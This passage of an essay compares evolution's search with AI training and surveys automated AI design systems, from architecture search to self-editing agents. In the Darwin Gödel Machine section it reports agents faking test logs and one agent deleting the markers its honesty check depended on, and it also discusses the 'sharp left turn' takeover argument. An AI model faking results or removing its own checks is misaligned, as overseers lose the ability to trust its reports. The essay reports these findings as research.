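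In a population of random genomes with G = 10^8 positions, the average individual has 50 million good positions, with a standard deviation of √G/2, or 5,000. The fitter half averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the population mean, so selection raises the mean by about 4,000 good positions. An asexual population can make this first gain too, but copies of its best genomes soon crowd out the rest, and further gains then depend on new mutations. Without sex, useful mutations that arise in two different animals can't come together in one descendant, so the two lineages compete. Sex combines these mutations, and by reshuffling the parents' genes it also restores most of the variation that selection removed.

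The asexual population gains one bit per generation, so it needs about 50 million generations to correct the remaining 50 million positions. The sexual population needs roughly 20,000. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) likewise reports that sexual reproduction yields a gain per generation that rises as the square root of the number of genes, compared with one unit without it.

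A theorem in *information geometry 16* shows that the square of the rate at which a population learns equals the variance of its fitness. A population whose members are all equally fit therefore learns nothing, which helps explain why variety matters so much.

Worden rejects MacKay's result because the effects of real genes aren't simply additive. Whether a protein works depends on how its whole chain folds, and a series of chemical reactions fails if any one of its enzymes does. He argues that fitness is more like a product than a sum. But a product of many small, separate effects gives the same result, because the logarithm of a product is a sum and MacKay's selection depends only on who ranks in the top half. The model fails when a change helps only in combination with others, since sex breaks up good combinations as readily as it makes them. MacKay's rate is therefore more plausible for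 a trait like height, where many genes each contribute a little, than for the first appearance of a complex organ.

The two also measure different things: MacKay counts good positions in the genome, while Worden counts only information that shows in the body or behaviour of a species. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) measures how far selection has pushed genotype frequencies from what chance alone would produce. A similar calculation for MacKay's first generation gives less than half a bit, because 4,000 extra good positions among 10^8 barely change how often any one position is good. But later generations gain thousands of bits even on this measure, so the disagreement is not just about definitions.

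Selection also has to preserve earlier gains. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky notes that mammals miscopy about one DNA base in 10^8 per generation, and that most selection goes into removing such errors. He inferred a limit on how much information a genome can maintain, but computer simulations did not support his mathematics.

### A small genome and a large brain

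The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each can be any of four kinds, which takes two bits to record, so the genome's raw capacity is 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. A brain has roughly 10^14 connections among nearly 10^11 neurons. Recording where one connection leads takes about 37 bits, so a full wiring list would need about 4 × 10^15 bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. A language model with 70 billion weights, at 16 bits each, takes up 140 gigabytes, about 180 times the genome's capacity.

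Experiments by Shuvaev and colleagues on the genomic bottleneck show how a small genome might describe so much wiring. The researchers gave each artificial neuron a short binary label and trained a small second network to predict the weight of the connection between any two neurons from their labels. The small network stands in for the genome, and running it on every pair of labels produces all the connection weights.

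Suppose two layers of 1,000 neurons have a million connections between them. If each neuron has a ten-digit label, the second network needs 20 inputs, and with 50 neurons in its middle layer it has about 1,000 weights, a thousandfold compression. This works only if the wiring has regularities that the labels can capture, and the good performance of the restored networks suggests that useful wiring often does.

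A search over the small code has far fewer numbers to get right, so a blind outer loop is more plausible. But Shuvaev and colleagues used gradients to find their codes, so the experiments don't show that random mutation would have found them.

### One random direction among billions

A gradient supplies far more information per trial than selection does. Suppose a network has d weights and g is the gradient of its score, with one component for each weight. A blind search picks a random direction u, of length 1, and measures how fast the score changes along it. That rate is g·u. Add up its square over d directions at right angles to one another, and the total is |g|², by Pythagoras' theorem. No direction is special to a random search, so each has the same expected share:

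average of (g·u)² = |g|²/d

For a network with seven billion weights, the squared slope along a random direction is on average one seven-billionth of the squared slope along the steepest direction. The slope itself is typically about 1/84,000 of the steepest slope, since the square root of seven billion is about 84,000.

Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate a gradient, works backwards through the network from the error in its output. It calculates all seven billion components of the gradient using about three times the computation of running the network once. A search that changed one weight at a time would have to run the network about seven billion times to get the same information.

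This is the main reason to doubt that evolution's computation is a good guide to how much AI training needs. But backpropagation requires a score that changes smoothly with the weights. It doesn't work when the score comes from a laboratory experiment or a count of surviving offspring, and it can't determine whether a program should have been written differently.

### Tuning language models without gradients

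Blind perturbation has done much better than the 1/d calculation seems to allow. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) tuned all the weights of language models with up to eight billion weights, using a population of only 30. Earlier work had used populations of 10,000 or more on networks with at most a few million weights.

An evolution strategy is an evolutionary algorithm for lists of numbers. In each round, Qiu and colleagues made 30 copies of the model and added a little random noise to every weight in each copy. They scored the copies on a set of problems and rescaled the scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then moved the original model's weights by the average of the 30 noise patterns, each multiplied by its copy's rescaled score. A copy that scored below average therefore moved the weights in the opposite direction from its noise.

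The main test was Countdown, a puzzle where the model combines given numbers to reach a target. PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement-learning methods, were the baselines, and every method had the same number of trials.

| Model | Accuracy before tuning | PPO | GRPO (better version) | Evolution strategy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
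| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 20.1% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

In most cases, the evolution strategy matched reinforcement learning with less than a fifth as many trials, though the comparison used only one kind of arithmetic puzzle. The result doesn't show that blind variation beats an exact gradient, because reinforcement learning has no exact gradient of the reward either. It uses backpropagation to make a successful answer more likely, but a single score for the whole answer doesn't show which of its hundreds of words made it succeed.

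Qiu and colleagues could only guess why 30 copies were enough. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) offers an explanation. The strategy moves a model 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in useful ones. This is about the ratio expected from random sampling, since the noise in an average of N random directions is roughly √(d/N) times the signal for a model with d weights, or 15,000 for seven billion weights and 30 copies. The irrelevant movement does little harm as long as the score hardly changes along those directions, and becomes harmful only where the score curves downwards.

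A simple approximation shows why a small population need not be wasteful. Let η be the size of the step, h the downward curvature along the gradient, and C the total of the curvatures in all directions. The expected gain from one round is about:

η|g|² − ½η²|g|²(h + C/N)

The C/N term accounts for the noise. With the best step size, the gain is |g|²/2(h + C/N). A larger population therefore gains more per round, but no more per trial, because each round needs more trials. Progress per trial depends mainly on C. If the score curved equally in all seven billion directions, C would be enormous and progress very slow. But if it curves sharply in only a few thousand, the other directions add little to C. Qiu and colleagues similarly guessed that tuning a language model in effect involves far fewer dimensions than the model has weights.

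Even 30 may be more than necessary. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) found that a population of two could improve models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on school mathematics and on sorting questions by type, provided the scores were not rescaled. Rescaling turns any two unequal scores into +1 and −1, so a lucky difference of one answer changes the model as much as a large, genuine one. Cho and Han do not claim that two copies are always enough, and when both give the same number of right answers, the model learns nothing from that round.

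Researchers have also made each trial easier to run. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduced EGGROLL, which builds the noise for a table of weights by multiplying one random column by one random row. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 needs 8,192 random numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that at this size the shortcut adds only 0.098% to the sampling noise. Their improved version needs one trial per direction instead of two. It beat the original in 11 of 14 comparisons on models with up to 14 billion weights and never did significantly worse.

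All these language models had already been pretrained by gradient descent. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* also pretrained a language model from scratch with EGGROLL, which was feasible only with large populations. A model that can already do arithmetic and read English may need only a small change to use those skills on a puzzle, and many different changes may work. A random network still has to learn nearly everything. Natural selection usually had the easier task, because mutations alter a genome that already works, but it had to produce that genome by the same method.

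### Variation with a structure

Some biologists argue that evolution's variation isn't completely blind. The way embryos grow makes some changes much more likely than others, even though mutations arise without regard to what an animal will need. If a mutation lengthens a leg, for example, the nerves and blood vessels can follow without mutations of their own. They grow in many directions, and the branches that reach something useful survive. One genetic change therefore produces a coordinated change in the body, so many more mutations can be useful than if every part had to change separately. Biologists call a lineage's capacity to produce useful variation its evolvability.

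Evolvability can itself evolve. *How Can Evolution Learn?*, a 2016 paper by the computer scientist Richard Watson and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry, compares evolution with learning. When selection repeatedly favours two traits together, it can also favour interactions between genes that make those traits vary together. Some neural networks learn in much the same way, by strengthening the connections between neurons that are active at the same time. A trained network can respond sensibly to new inputs, and a developmental system shaped by past environments may similarly produce suitable new bodies when conditions change.

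Erden and Faltings (2025) argue in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* that the standard twentieth-century theory of evolution left out how organisms produce structure, such as repeated parts and separate modules, and gave no reason to expect evolution to speed up. Life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, complex cells about 2 billion, multicellular organisms about 1 billion and the human genus about 3 million, a pattern they describe as exponential growth in complexity. They think current machine learning has a similar gap, since it adjusts a mass of unstructured weights to fit the average of its data and overwrites old knowledge when the data change. But Mills and colleagues' account of oxygen could also explain the late acceleration, without any improvement in the search.

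These arguments narrow the gap between evolution and informed search, but most of it remains. Structured development makes each bit of information from selection more useful, just as a good choice of building blocks helps an engineer, but it doesn't increase the number of bits. It also reflects what helped in the past, so unlike a gradient, it can't direct the next mutation toward what would help in the present environment.

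### How learning guides selection

Learning can also help selection, even though nothing an animal learns enters its genes. This is the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who described it in 1896. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan demonstrated it in 1987 with a problem designed to be very hard for selection alone. Their simulated organisms had 20 genes, which set 20 switches in a small network. Only one of the 2^20 (about a million) possible settings gave any benefit. Getting 19 switches right was no better than getting none right, so selection among fixed settings could not approach the solution gradually.

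Hinton and Nowlan then let genes leave some switches open, to be set by learning. At the start, each gene had a 25% chance of being right, a 25% chance of being wrong and a 50% chance of being open. Each of the 1,000 organisms made up to 1,000 random guesses at the settings of its open switches. Those that found the answer sooner had more offspring, up to 20 times as many as those that never found it.

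An organism could succeed only if none of its genes was wrong, and the chance of that was 0.75^20, or about 1 in 300. The first generation would contain about three such organisms, each with nearly a one in five chance of finding the answer by guessing. Once one succeeded, its genes spread. Its offspring inherited the open switches and had to guess again, but those with more switches already right found the answer faster, so selection built the right settings into the genes. The wrong settings soon almost disappeared. Many switches stayed open, because an organism with only a few left to guess learned so quickly that it would have gained little from being born with them set.

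Learning turned an isolated peak into a slope that selection could climb, but it didn't reduce the number of guesses by much. A thousand organisms with a thousand guesses each make a million guesses per generation, about as many as there are possible settings. Learning saves time and energy because a guess during a lifetime takes much less of both than producing a new organism. In automated AI design, an outer loop saves computation in a similar way if a training run can try many possibilities with much less computation than it takes to start another run.

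### Three speeds of adaptation

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares animals that can't pass on what they learn with AI systems that can. In each generation of its model, the environment is in one of two states. Every individual chooses between two actions, and only those whose action suits the state have offspring. If the first state occurs with probability p, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when a fraction p of its members choose the action that suits it. A lineage whose members all chose the same action would die out the first time the other state occurred.

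If a fraction f choose the first action instead, the lineage loses some growth. Lo and Zhao call this loss growth regret:

R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For small errors, doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss.

Lo and Zhao then change p from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new best way, and the rest follow the old one. Under Darwinian evolution, behaviour is fixed at birth, so the population improves only as the rare lineage spreads. Under Lamarckian evolution, the others also learn, closing 10% of the remaining gap to the new best behaviour in each generation, and their offspring inherit the result. Under agent-directed evolution, the others first generate one or more variants of themselves, keep the best and then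 learn as before. Each variant closes a random share of the gap, up to a maximum ρ, here 50%.

| Regret left, as a share of the original | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 125 generations | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Most of the Darwinian delay is the wait for the rare lineage to become common, which takes about 114 generations by Lo and Zhao's formula. The wait grows without limit as the lineage gets rarer. The model leaves out mutation, so if nobody has the right behaviour at the start, Darwinian evolution never produces it.

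In this example, the long-run ranking holds only if learning closes more than 7.8% of the gap per generation. Below that rate, selection eventually improves the population faster, but it may take a long time to catch up. Even if learning closed only 5% of the gap per generation, it would reduce regret to 1% in about 45 generations, less than a third of the time Darwinian selection would take.

More variants always help, but on hard problems the benefit has a limit. However many variants an agent tries, the best can close at most a share ρ of the gap, and ρ is lower for harder problems. When ρ is 50%, an unlimited number of variants would give less than twice the speed reached with one. If a single variant could close the whole gap, the benefit would have no limit but would grow only with the logarithm of the number of variants. Ten thousand variants would then add about ten times as much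 speed as one.

An agent with limited computation should therefore try fewer variants on harder problems. Suppose each variant takes a tenth as much computation as a generation's learning. Lo and Zhao's formula then gives three as the most efficient number of variants when each can close up to half the gap, and two when each can close only up to a tenth.

The model makes informed search look better than it is, because every variant moves in the right direction and an evaluator always recognizes the best one. Real proposals, including those from language models, are often wrong, as most were in Karpathy's experiment. Lo and Zhao also show that faster search toward the wrong target only reaches the wrong behaviour sooner. The model is most useful for separating the benefits of inheriting what was learned from those of trying more variants. In the example, inheritance alone cuts the time from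 145 generations to 22.

### Culture as a second inheritance

Humans acquired something like Lamarckian inheritance when they began to pass on knowledge through culture. Some writers on AI safety see humanity's rapid rise afterward as a precedent for AI. They expect a "sharp left turn", in which training produces an inner learner that suddenly improves much faster than the process that made it, and faster than people can keep it safe.

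Quintin Pope thinks the human jump had a cause that AI development doesn't share. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, he points out that most animals lose everything they have learned when they die, so only genes carry information to the next generation. If a brain makes two updates a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time selection makes one. Once people could pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learned, culture advanced about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

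On this account, brains improved smoothly, and the jump came when humans found a way around a huge waste. AI developers avoid waste on that scale by putting most of their computation into training one large model rather than millions of small learners that they delete. Pope notes that the original version of Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning used 10 to 40 times as much computation in its inner loop as in its outer loop, and that later researchers got about the same results with almost no computation in the inner loop. He sees no reason to expect the same kind of jump in AI, because he thinks no similar billionfold gain is available.

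The figure of 100,000 is very rough because it treats one update to a brain as equal to one generation of selection. If MacKay is right that a sexual population can gain thousands of bits per generation, culture's advantage could be much smaller. Pope's explanation still works with a smaller factor, since culture changes faster than genes.

A more serious objection is that smooth improvement can cause a sudden change. Suppose each generation retains 95% of its parents' knowledge and adds another 4%. Knowledge then shrinks over time. If slightly better brains add 6% instead, it grows without limit. Many animals learn from one another without building up anything like science, so a modest change in the human brain may have taken our ancestors past such a threshold. AI systems may have a similar threshold. Byrnes expects models that learn from other models to accumulate mistakes faster than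 discoveries. If he is right about current models, a small gain in their reliability could make discoveries accumulate faster than mistakes.

Today's language models also lose some of what they learn. A model may work out how to solve a problem over thousands of steps and keep nothing from it once the task ends, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. A method for retaining such lessons could bring a sudden improvement. But developers can already train a model on the text of its own reasoning, whereas evolution had no way to write an animal's observations into its genes. The waste is also much smaller than in evolution. A model trained with 10^27 FLOP would have to perform 10^36 FLOP in use to exceed its training by a factor of a billion, which would occupy the New Carlisle data centre for about 45 million years.

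Pope thinks AI systems could cause very rapid progress by contributing to AI research or by seeking out the training data they need. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human case and easier to study in advance. AI systems already do a good deal of AI research, so that route matters more now than whether evolution's jump will repeat.

Pope's reassurance also depends on how developers build AI. An outer loop that trained each learner from scratch and then deleted it would recreate the waste he describes. He says such a process would inevitably go through a sharp left turn once learners could build on their predecessors' progress. The simplest version of Clune's plan works this way. Its designers could avoid the problem by letting new learners inherit weights, code or notes from the start, so that the gains from inheritance arrive gradually.

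## Experiments in automated AI design

Since 2016, researchers have used outer loops to design nearly every part of an AI system, from the layout of a network's layers to the code of agents that do AI research. The early searches changed designs at random or with the help of a small trained network, but in most recent ones a language model proposes the changes. People always fixed part of the design in advance, and we should attribute less of the result to the search when they fixed more.

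### Architecture search

Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google began the first large wave of this work with *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A small recurrent network, the controller, designed an image-recognition network one choice at a time, setting features such as the size and number of filters in each layer. The program trained that network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and measured its accuracy on images it had not seen. Reinforcement learning then made the controller more likely to repeat choices that had led to accurate networks.

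The search trained 12,800 networks on 800 graphics chips (GPUs). According to a later Google paper, it took 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days, which is about 61 years on one chip. The best network misclassified 3.65% of the test images, roughly matching the best human designs of the time. But Zoph and Le had already decided that it would be a stack of convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image, so the search chose only the dimensions and wiring of a familiar kind of network.

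In 2018, Esteban Real and colleagues used an evolutionary search to design a network that beat the best human designs, as they describe in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*. The program kept a population of 100 designs. At each step, it drew 25 at random, copied the best of them with one random change, trained the copy, and discarded the oldest design in the population, whatever its score. A design could therefore last only through descendants that also scored well, which stopped one lucky training run from dominating the search. The program trained about 20,000 networks in a week on 450 GPUs. Here too, people narrowed the problem, because the search designed only small modules and the researchers stacked copies of them in a fixed pattern.

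Real and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning and random choice in the same search space. Evolution improved fastest at first, but reinforcement learning ended at about the same accuracy. Random choice did only slightly worse. After the researchers enlarged the networks, its error on CIFAR-10 was about 4%, compared with about 3.5% for the other two methods.

Methods that needed less computation soon complicated the comparison. ENAS and DARTS, both from 2018, trained one large network that contained every candidate as a part, so the candidates shared weights and did not each need training from scratch. ENAS chose among the parts by reinforcement learning, and DARTS used gradient descent. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar kept the shared weights but picked candidates at random.

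| Search | How it chose designs | GPU-days | Error on CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real and colleagues | Evolution | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| ENAS | Reinforcement learning, shared weights | 0.5 | 2.89% |
| DARTS | Gradient, shared weights | 4 | 2.76% |
| Li and Talwalkar | Random choice, shared weights | 2.7 | 2.85% |

Random choice came within 0.3 percentage points of evolution with about a thousandth of the computation. It did well because the researchers had built the search space from parts they knew worked, so most of the networks in it were good. These experiments are therefore poor evidence that selection can discover designs, but they show that a program can take over much of an engineer's tuning.

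### Searching for the learning algorithm

Real, Liang, So and Le removed most of these restrictions in *AutoML-Zero* (2020), the system that Byrnes's critics cited against him. Each candidate was a program with three sections: one to set up its memory, one to make a prediction and one to learn from an example. All three started empty. A mutation added or deleted an instruction, changed part of an instruction, or rewrote a whole section at random. The instructions came from a list of 65 mathematical operations, such as adding numbers, multiplying matrices and drawing random values. The list had no operations specific to machine learning and no ready-made way to calculate a gradient.

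The researchers scored the programs on how well they distinguished two categories of small images. The search rediscovered a simple linear model trained by gradient descent, and then a two-layer neural network trained by backpropagation. Its best program also added noise to its inputs, rescaled its gradients and averaged its weights during training, all techniques that people had already invented. This program reached about 84% accuracy, compared with 82% for a hand-designed two-layer network.

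Selection mattered a great deal in this space, where a good program could be as rare as one in 10^12, and evolution's advantage over random search grew with the difficulty of the task. The search could run so many trials because each was tiny, and one processor core could test thousands of programs a second. The result therefore doesn't refute Byrnes's argument from slow trials. AutoML-Zero did design a learning algorithm with little help, but it reached roughly the methods of the 1980s, and a search for something better than today's methods would need far longer trials.

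A later Google project, *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), shows the value of a good starting point. The project searched for a better optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes in a network's weights. None of two million random programs was as good as AdamW, the standard optimizer, so the researchers started the evolutionary search from AdamW itself. They then removed redundant instructions from the winning program to produce Lion, which determines only whether each weight should go up or down and changes every weight by the same amount. Lion needs less memory than AdamW and trained several kinds of large network better.

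The most impressive learning rule so far came from an outer loop that used gradients. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), by Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes the rule. A researcher ordinarily writes the formula by which a game-playing agent learns from its rewards, but here a second neural network, the meta-network, replaced the formula. It took a stretch of the agent's play as input and produced targets for the agent's choices and predictions. The agent then adjusted its weights to bring its outputs closer to those targets. Some of the predictions had no assigned meaning, so the meta-network could determine what they represented.

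Many agents learned in this way across 57 Atari games. The outer loop calculated how a small change to the meta-network would have affected the agents' later rewards, and adjusted the network to increase them. The resulting rule beat the best human-designed ones on Atari, including DeepMind's own MuZero, and also worked well on games that had not been used to discover it. Finding it took about 600 million steps of play per game, as many as three ordinary experiments on the same games, and 64 hours on 1,024 cores of Google's AI chips. A second rule, discovered on 103 environments, did better on unfamiliar games, so the choice of environments also mattered.

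This result is a counterexample to the view that people will always write the learning algorithm. The rule consists of weights that nobody wrote, although the researchers chose the form of the agent's outputs, supplied some conventional predictions of future reward, and required learning to work by matching targets. The result also supports Clune's decision not to insist on evolution, since using a gradient through the learning process produced a better rule than random mutation ever has, and with far fewer trials.

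### AlphaEvolve

A gradient is no use for deciding how to rewrite a program, but a language model can suggest plausible edits. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve puts such a model inside an evolutionary algorithm. Novikov and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that runs roughly as follows:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs any version of the program and returns its scores.
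2. AlphaEvolve stores the program and its scores in a database.
3. It picks a parent program from the database, together with a few other past programs for inspiration, and puts them in a prompt along with their scores and any background the person has provided.
4. A language model replies with edits, each pairing a piece of the existing code with its replacement.
5. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the evaluation function, starting with easy tests so that bad candidates drop out early.
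6. It adds the new program to the database and returns to step 3.

AlphaEvolve's database kept good programs of several different types and divided them into separate populations so that one early success did not take over. Two versions of Google's Gemini model wrote the edits, a fast one that produced many and a stronger one that occasionally produced better ideas. AlphaEvolve could evolve whole files of code with thousands of proposals, whereas FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, had needed millions from a weaker model to evolve short functions.

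AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. This was the first improvement in that setting on a 1969 method that needs 49. AlphaEvolve also sped up a piece of code used to train Gemini, the model that drives it, by 23%. This shortened the whole training run by about 1%.

Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of the system mattered, using matrix multiplication and a problem about packing spheres. One version removed evolution by giving the language model the same starting program every time. With the same models, this version did clearly worse than the full system. Versions that used only the smaller model or left background information out of the prompt also did clearly worse. Building on earlier successes helped, but so did a better model and the information people gave it.

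In 2026, DeepMind researchers applied AlphaEvolve to learning algorithms for games with hidden information, such as poker. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, by Li, Schultz, Hennes and Lanctot, starts from counterfactual regret minimization, in which a program plays against itself and keeps a running total of how much better each alternative choice would have done, called its regret. The program then favours the choices with the highest regret. AlphaEvolve rewrote the code that adds up the regrets and turns them into a strategy. Its version discounts old regrets faster when the totals fluctuate widely, and leaves out the early part of the run when it averages its strategies. This version beat the best existing ones on most of the test games.

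The researchers chose the general method, the games and the score in advance. The score measured how much a perfect opponent could win against the resulting strategy. Within those limits, AlphaEvolve made a useful contribution to the design of a learning algorithm. People had been improving the same method with similar adjustments for years, so the search automated an established line of research.

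### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve's own procedure stays the same while it runs. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, including Clune, let an agent edit itself. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never practical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tries the change and measures the result.

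The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and a small program that lets the model run commands and edit files. In each round, it picks a parent from an archive of past agents. A language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests an improvement to the agent's code, and the parent makes that change to a copy of itself. The new agent tries a set of programming problems, and gets more if it does well at first. It joins the archive as long as it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

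The weight for choosing agent i as the next parent is

w_i = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a_i − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n_i)

where a_i is the share of problems it solves and n_i is the number of working offspring it already has. An agent that solves 50% of the problems and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. One that solves only 30% but has no offspring gets 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be the next parent. The archive in this way gives weaker designs a chance to lead somewhere.

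The first agent solved 20% of the problems in a subset of SWE-bench, a set of real bugs and feature requests from open-source software. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50%. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and had learned to make several attempts at a problem and choose among them. Many of these gains remained when the researchers switched to a different language model. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

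Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with two restricted versions. In the first, each new agent had to build on the latest one, with no archive to return to. A single bad change could hold back everything after it, and progress was much smaller. In the second, the first agent made all the changes, so the agent making the changes never improved. This version did better than the first but worse than the full system. Selection and self-editing both seem to have helped, although the runs are too expensive to repeat often. The language model's weights and the rule for choosing parents never changed.

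Some agents also claimed to have run tests on their code when they had not, and wrote a false log that showed the tests passing. The log became part of the text the agent was reading, so the agent went on as if its changes had passed. The researchers tried to use the system to fix this, with a score that rewarded agents for not making up tool use. To detect made-up use, the score relied on markers that the software printed whenever an agent actually used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that printed the markers, despite an instruction to leave it alone. The researchers caught this because they could read every change in the archive.

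### Research agents that improve research agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that is good at fixing software will also be good at improving agents, which may not be true. AIDE², a system from Weco AI, a company that makes research agents, instead selects directly for skill at AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's two loops. In the inner loop, an agent tries to improve a piece of code within a fixed dollar budget. The tasks include training models, solving programming-contest puzzles and improving other agents. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first agent's code and keeps the new version if it gets a better average grade.

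The inner agent sees only a public score while it works, and the outer loop grades it on held-out data. This grading caught a good deal of false progress. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the public score.

In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own product, which its staff had developed over two years, scored 0.749. In two repeat runs, the outer agent kept only two and four rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on benchmarks that had not been used in the selection.

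| Benchmark | First agent | Final agent | Weco's product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programming contests | 1536 ± 33 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| Machine-learning competitions | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| Weather forecasting | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |
| Machine-learning research code | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

The final agent clearly improved on the first, even at weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks. The comparison with Weco's product is less decisive. On machine-learning competitions and research code, the differences are about the size of the measurement error or smaller. The final agent has a large lead in programming contests, but Weco's product did no better there than the simple agent the search started from, so its two years of human development had evidently focused on other tasks.

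The winning agent had changed how it chose what to work on. The first agent always tried to improve its best solution. The final one usually picks among five general strategies, such as a cautious edit or an aggressive rewrite, by choosing the strategy j with the highest value of

average score of j + √(2 ln n / n_j)

where n is the number of choices so far and n_j is how often it has chosen j. The second term is larger for strategies it has seldom tried. This is UCB1, a standard rule published in 2002. The agent also replaced the full history in its prompts with a short summary, which made some prompts about 50 times shorter and left more of the budget for further attempts.

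Better code around a model can make up for a weaker model. In the programming contests, Google's small Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 with the final agent's code. Anthropic's much stronger Fable 5 scored 1796 with the first agent's code. Both had a budget of $20 per run. In the machine-learning competitions, though, Fable 5 gained almost nothing from the better code.

Srikanth and colleagues also asked whether an improved agent is better at improving agents, as a self-accelerating process would require. They put an agent from halfway through the run in charge of the outer loop and compared it with Weco's product in the same role. After three runs of 50 steps each, the average grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The improved agent seemed to reach a similar grade in fewer steps, but three runs are too few to be sure, and the researchers could not afford a proper test. AIDE² has therefore produced repeated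 improvements, but the process has not been shown to speed up.

Huawei's Organon changes its method in the middle of a task. In *Organon*, Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fixed the starting program, the scoring function and a limit of 100 candidates per task. The agent could revise everything else, including how it picked parents, which programs it kept and how it diagnosed its own failures. It made its first revision after about four candidates and typically made eleven in all. On one contest problem, it found that large redesigns had succeeded only when they started from short programs, which its survival rule had been discarding. On another, it found that a rule it had written was keeping the five worst candidates. Correcting the rule brought back a discarded program, and the eventual winner descended from it.

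On ten programming-contest problems, Organon averaged 2479, while the best of three rival evolutionary systems averaged 2056. All four systems used the same language model and had 100 candidates each, but the comparison is not quite equal because Organon also uses the model to study its results and revise itself. Organon won three of four tests of GPU code but lost to other systems on two of three mathematical problems. Ahmed and colleagues leave it to future work to repeat the runs and test which revisions mattered.

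Both systems improve the code around a language model. In *ASI-Evolve*, Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the models themselves, where testing one candidate can take tens to hundreds of GPU-hours. They asked the system for a new attention layer, the part of a language model that relates each word to earlier ones, and required its computation to grow more slowly than the square of the text's length. The search started from DeltaNet, a human design of this type. Before the search, they gave the system about 150 notes drawn from 100 research papers.

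A language model then read the relevant notes and past results, wrote a new design, tested it and wrote an analysis for later rounds. Over 1,773 rounds, it produced 1,350 candidates, of which 105 beat DeltaNet. The best beat it by an average of 0.97 points across the benchmarks, nearly three times the gain from a recent human design. The system also found a way to clean training text that raised average scores by almost 4 points, and new reinforcement-learning formulas that beat GRPO, a standard method, by up to 12.5 points on a mathematics competition. These are useful improvements to important components, but people had already defined the role of each component.

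### Research without a ready-made score

All these systems started with a program and a score to improve. In two experiments in 2026, AI agents had to do more of a researcher's job, and they did much worse.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a new way of training language models after pretraining. For comparison, Epoch AI used SDPO, a recent human invention that the models had not seen, which was introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Standard reinforcement learning trains a model only on whether an attempt succeeded. SDPO also uses written feedback, such as a program's error message, and turns it into a detailed signal about what the model should have done differently.

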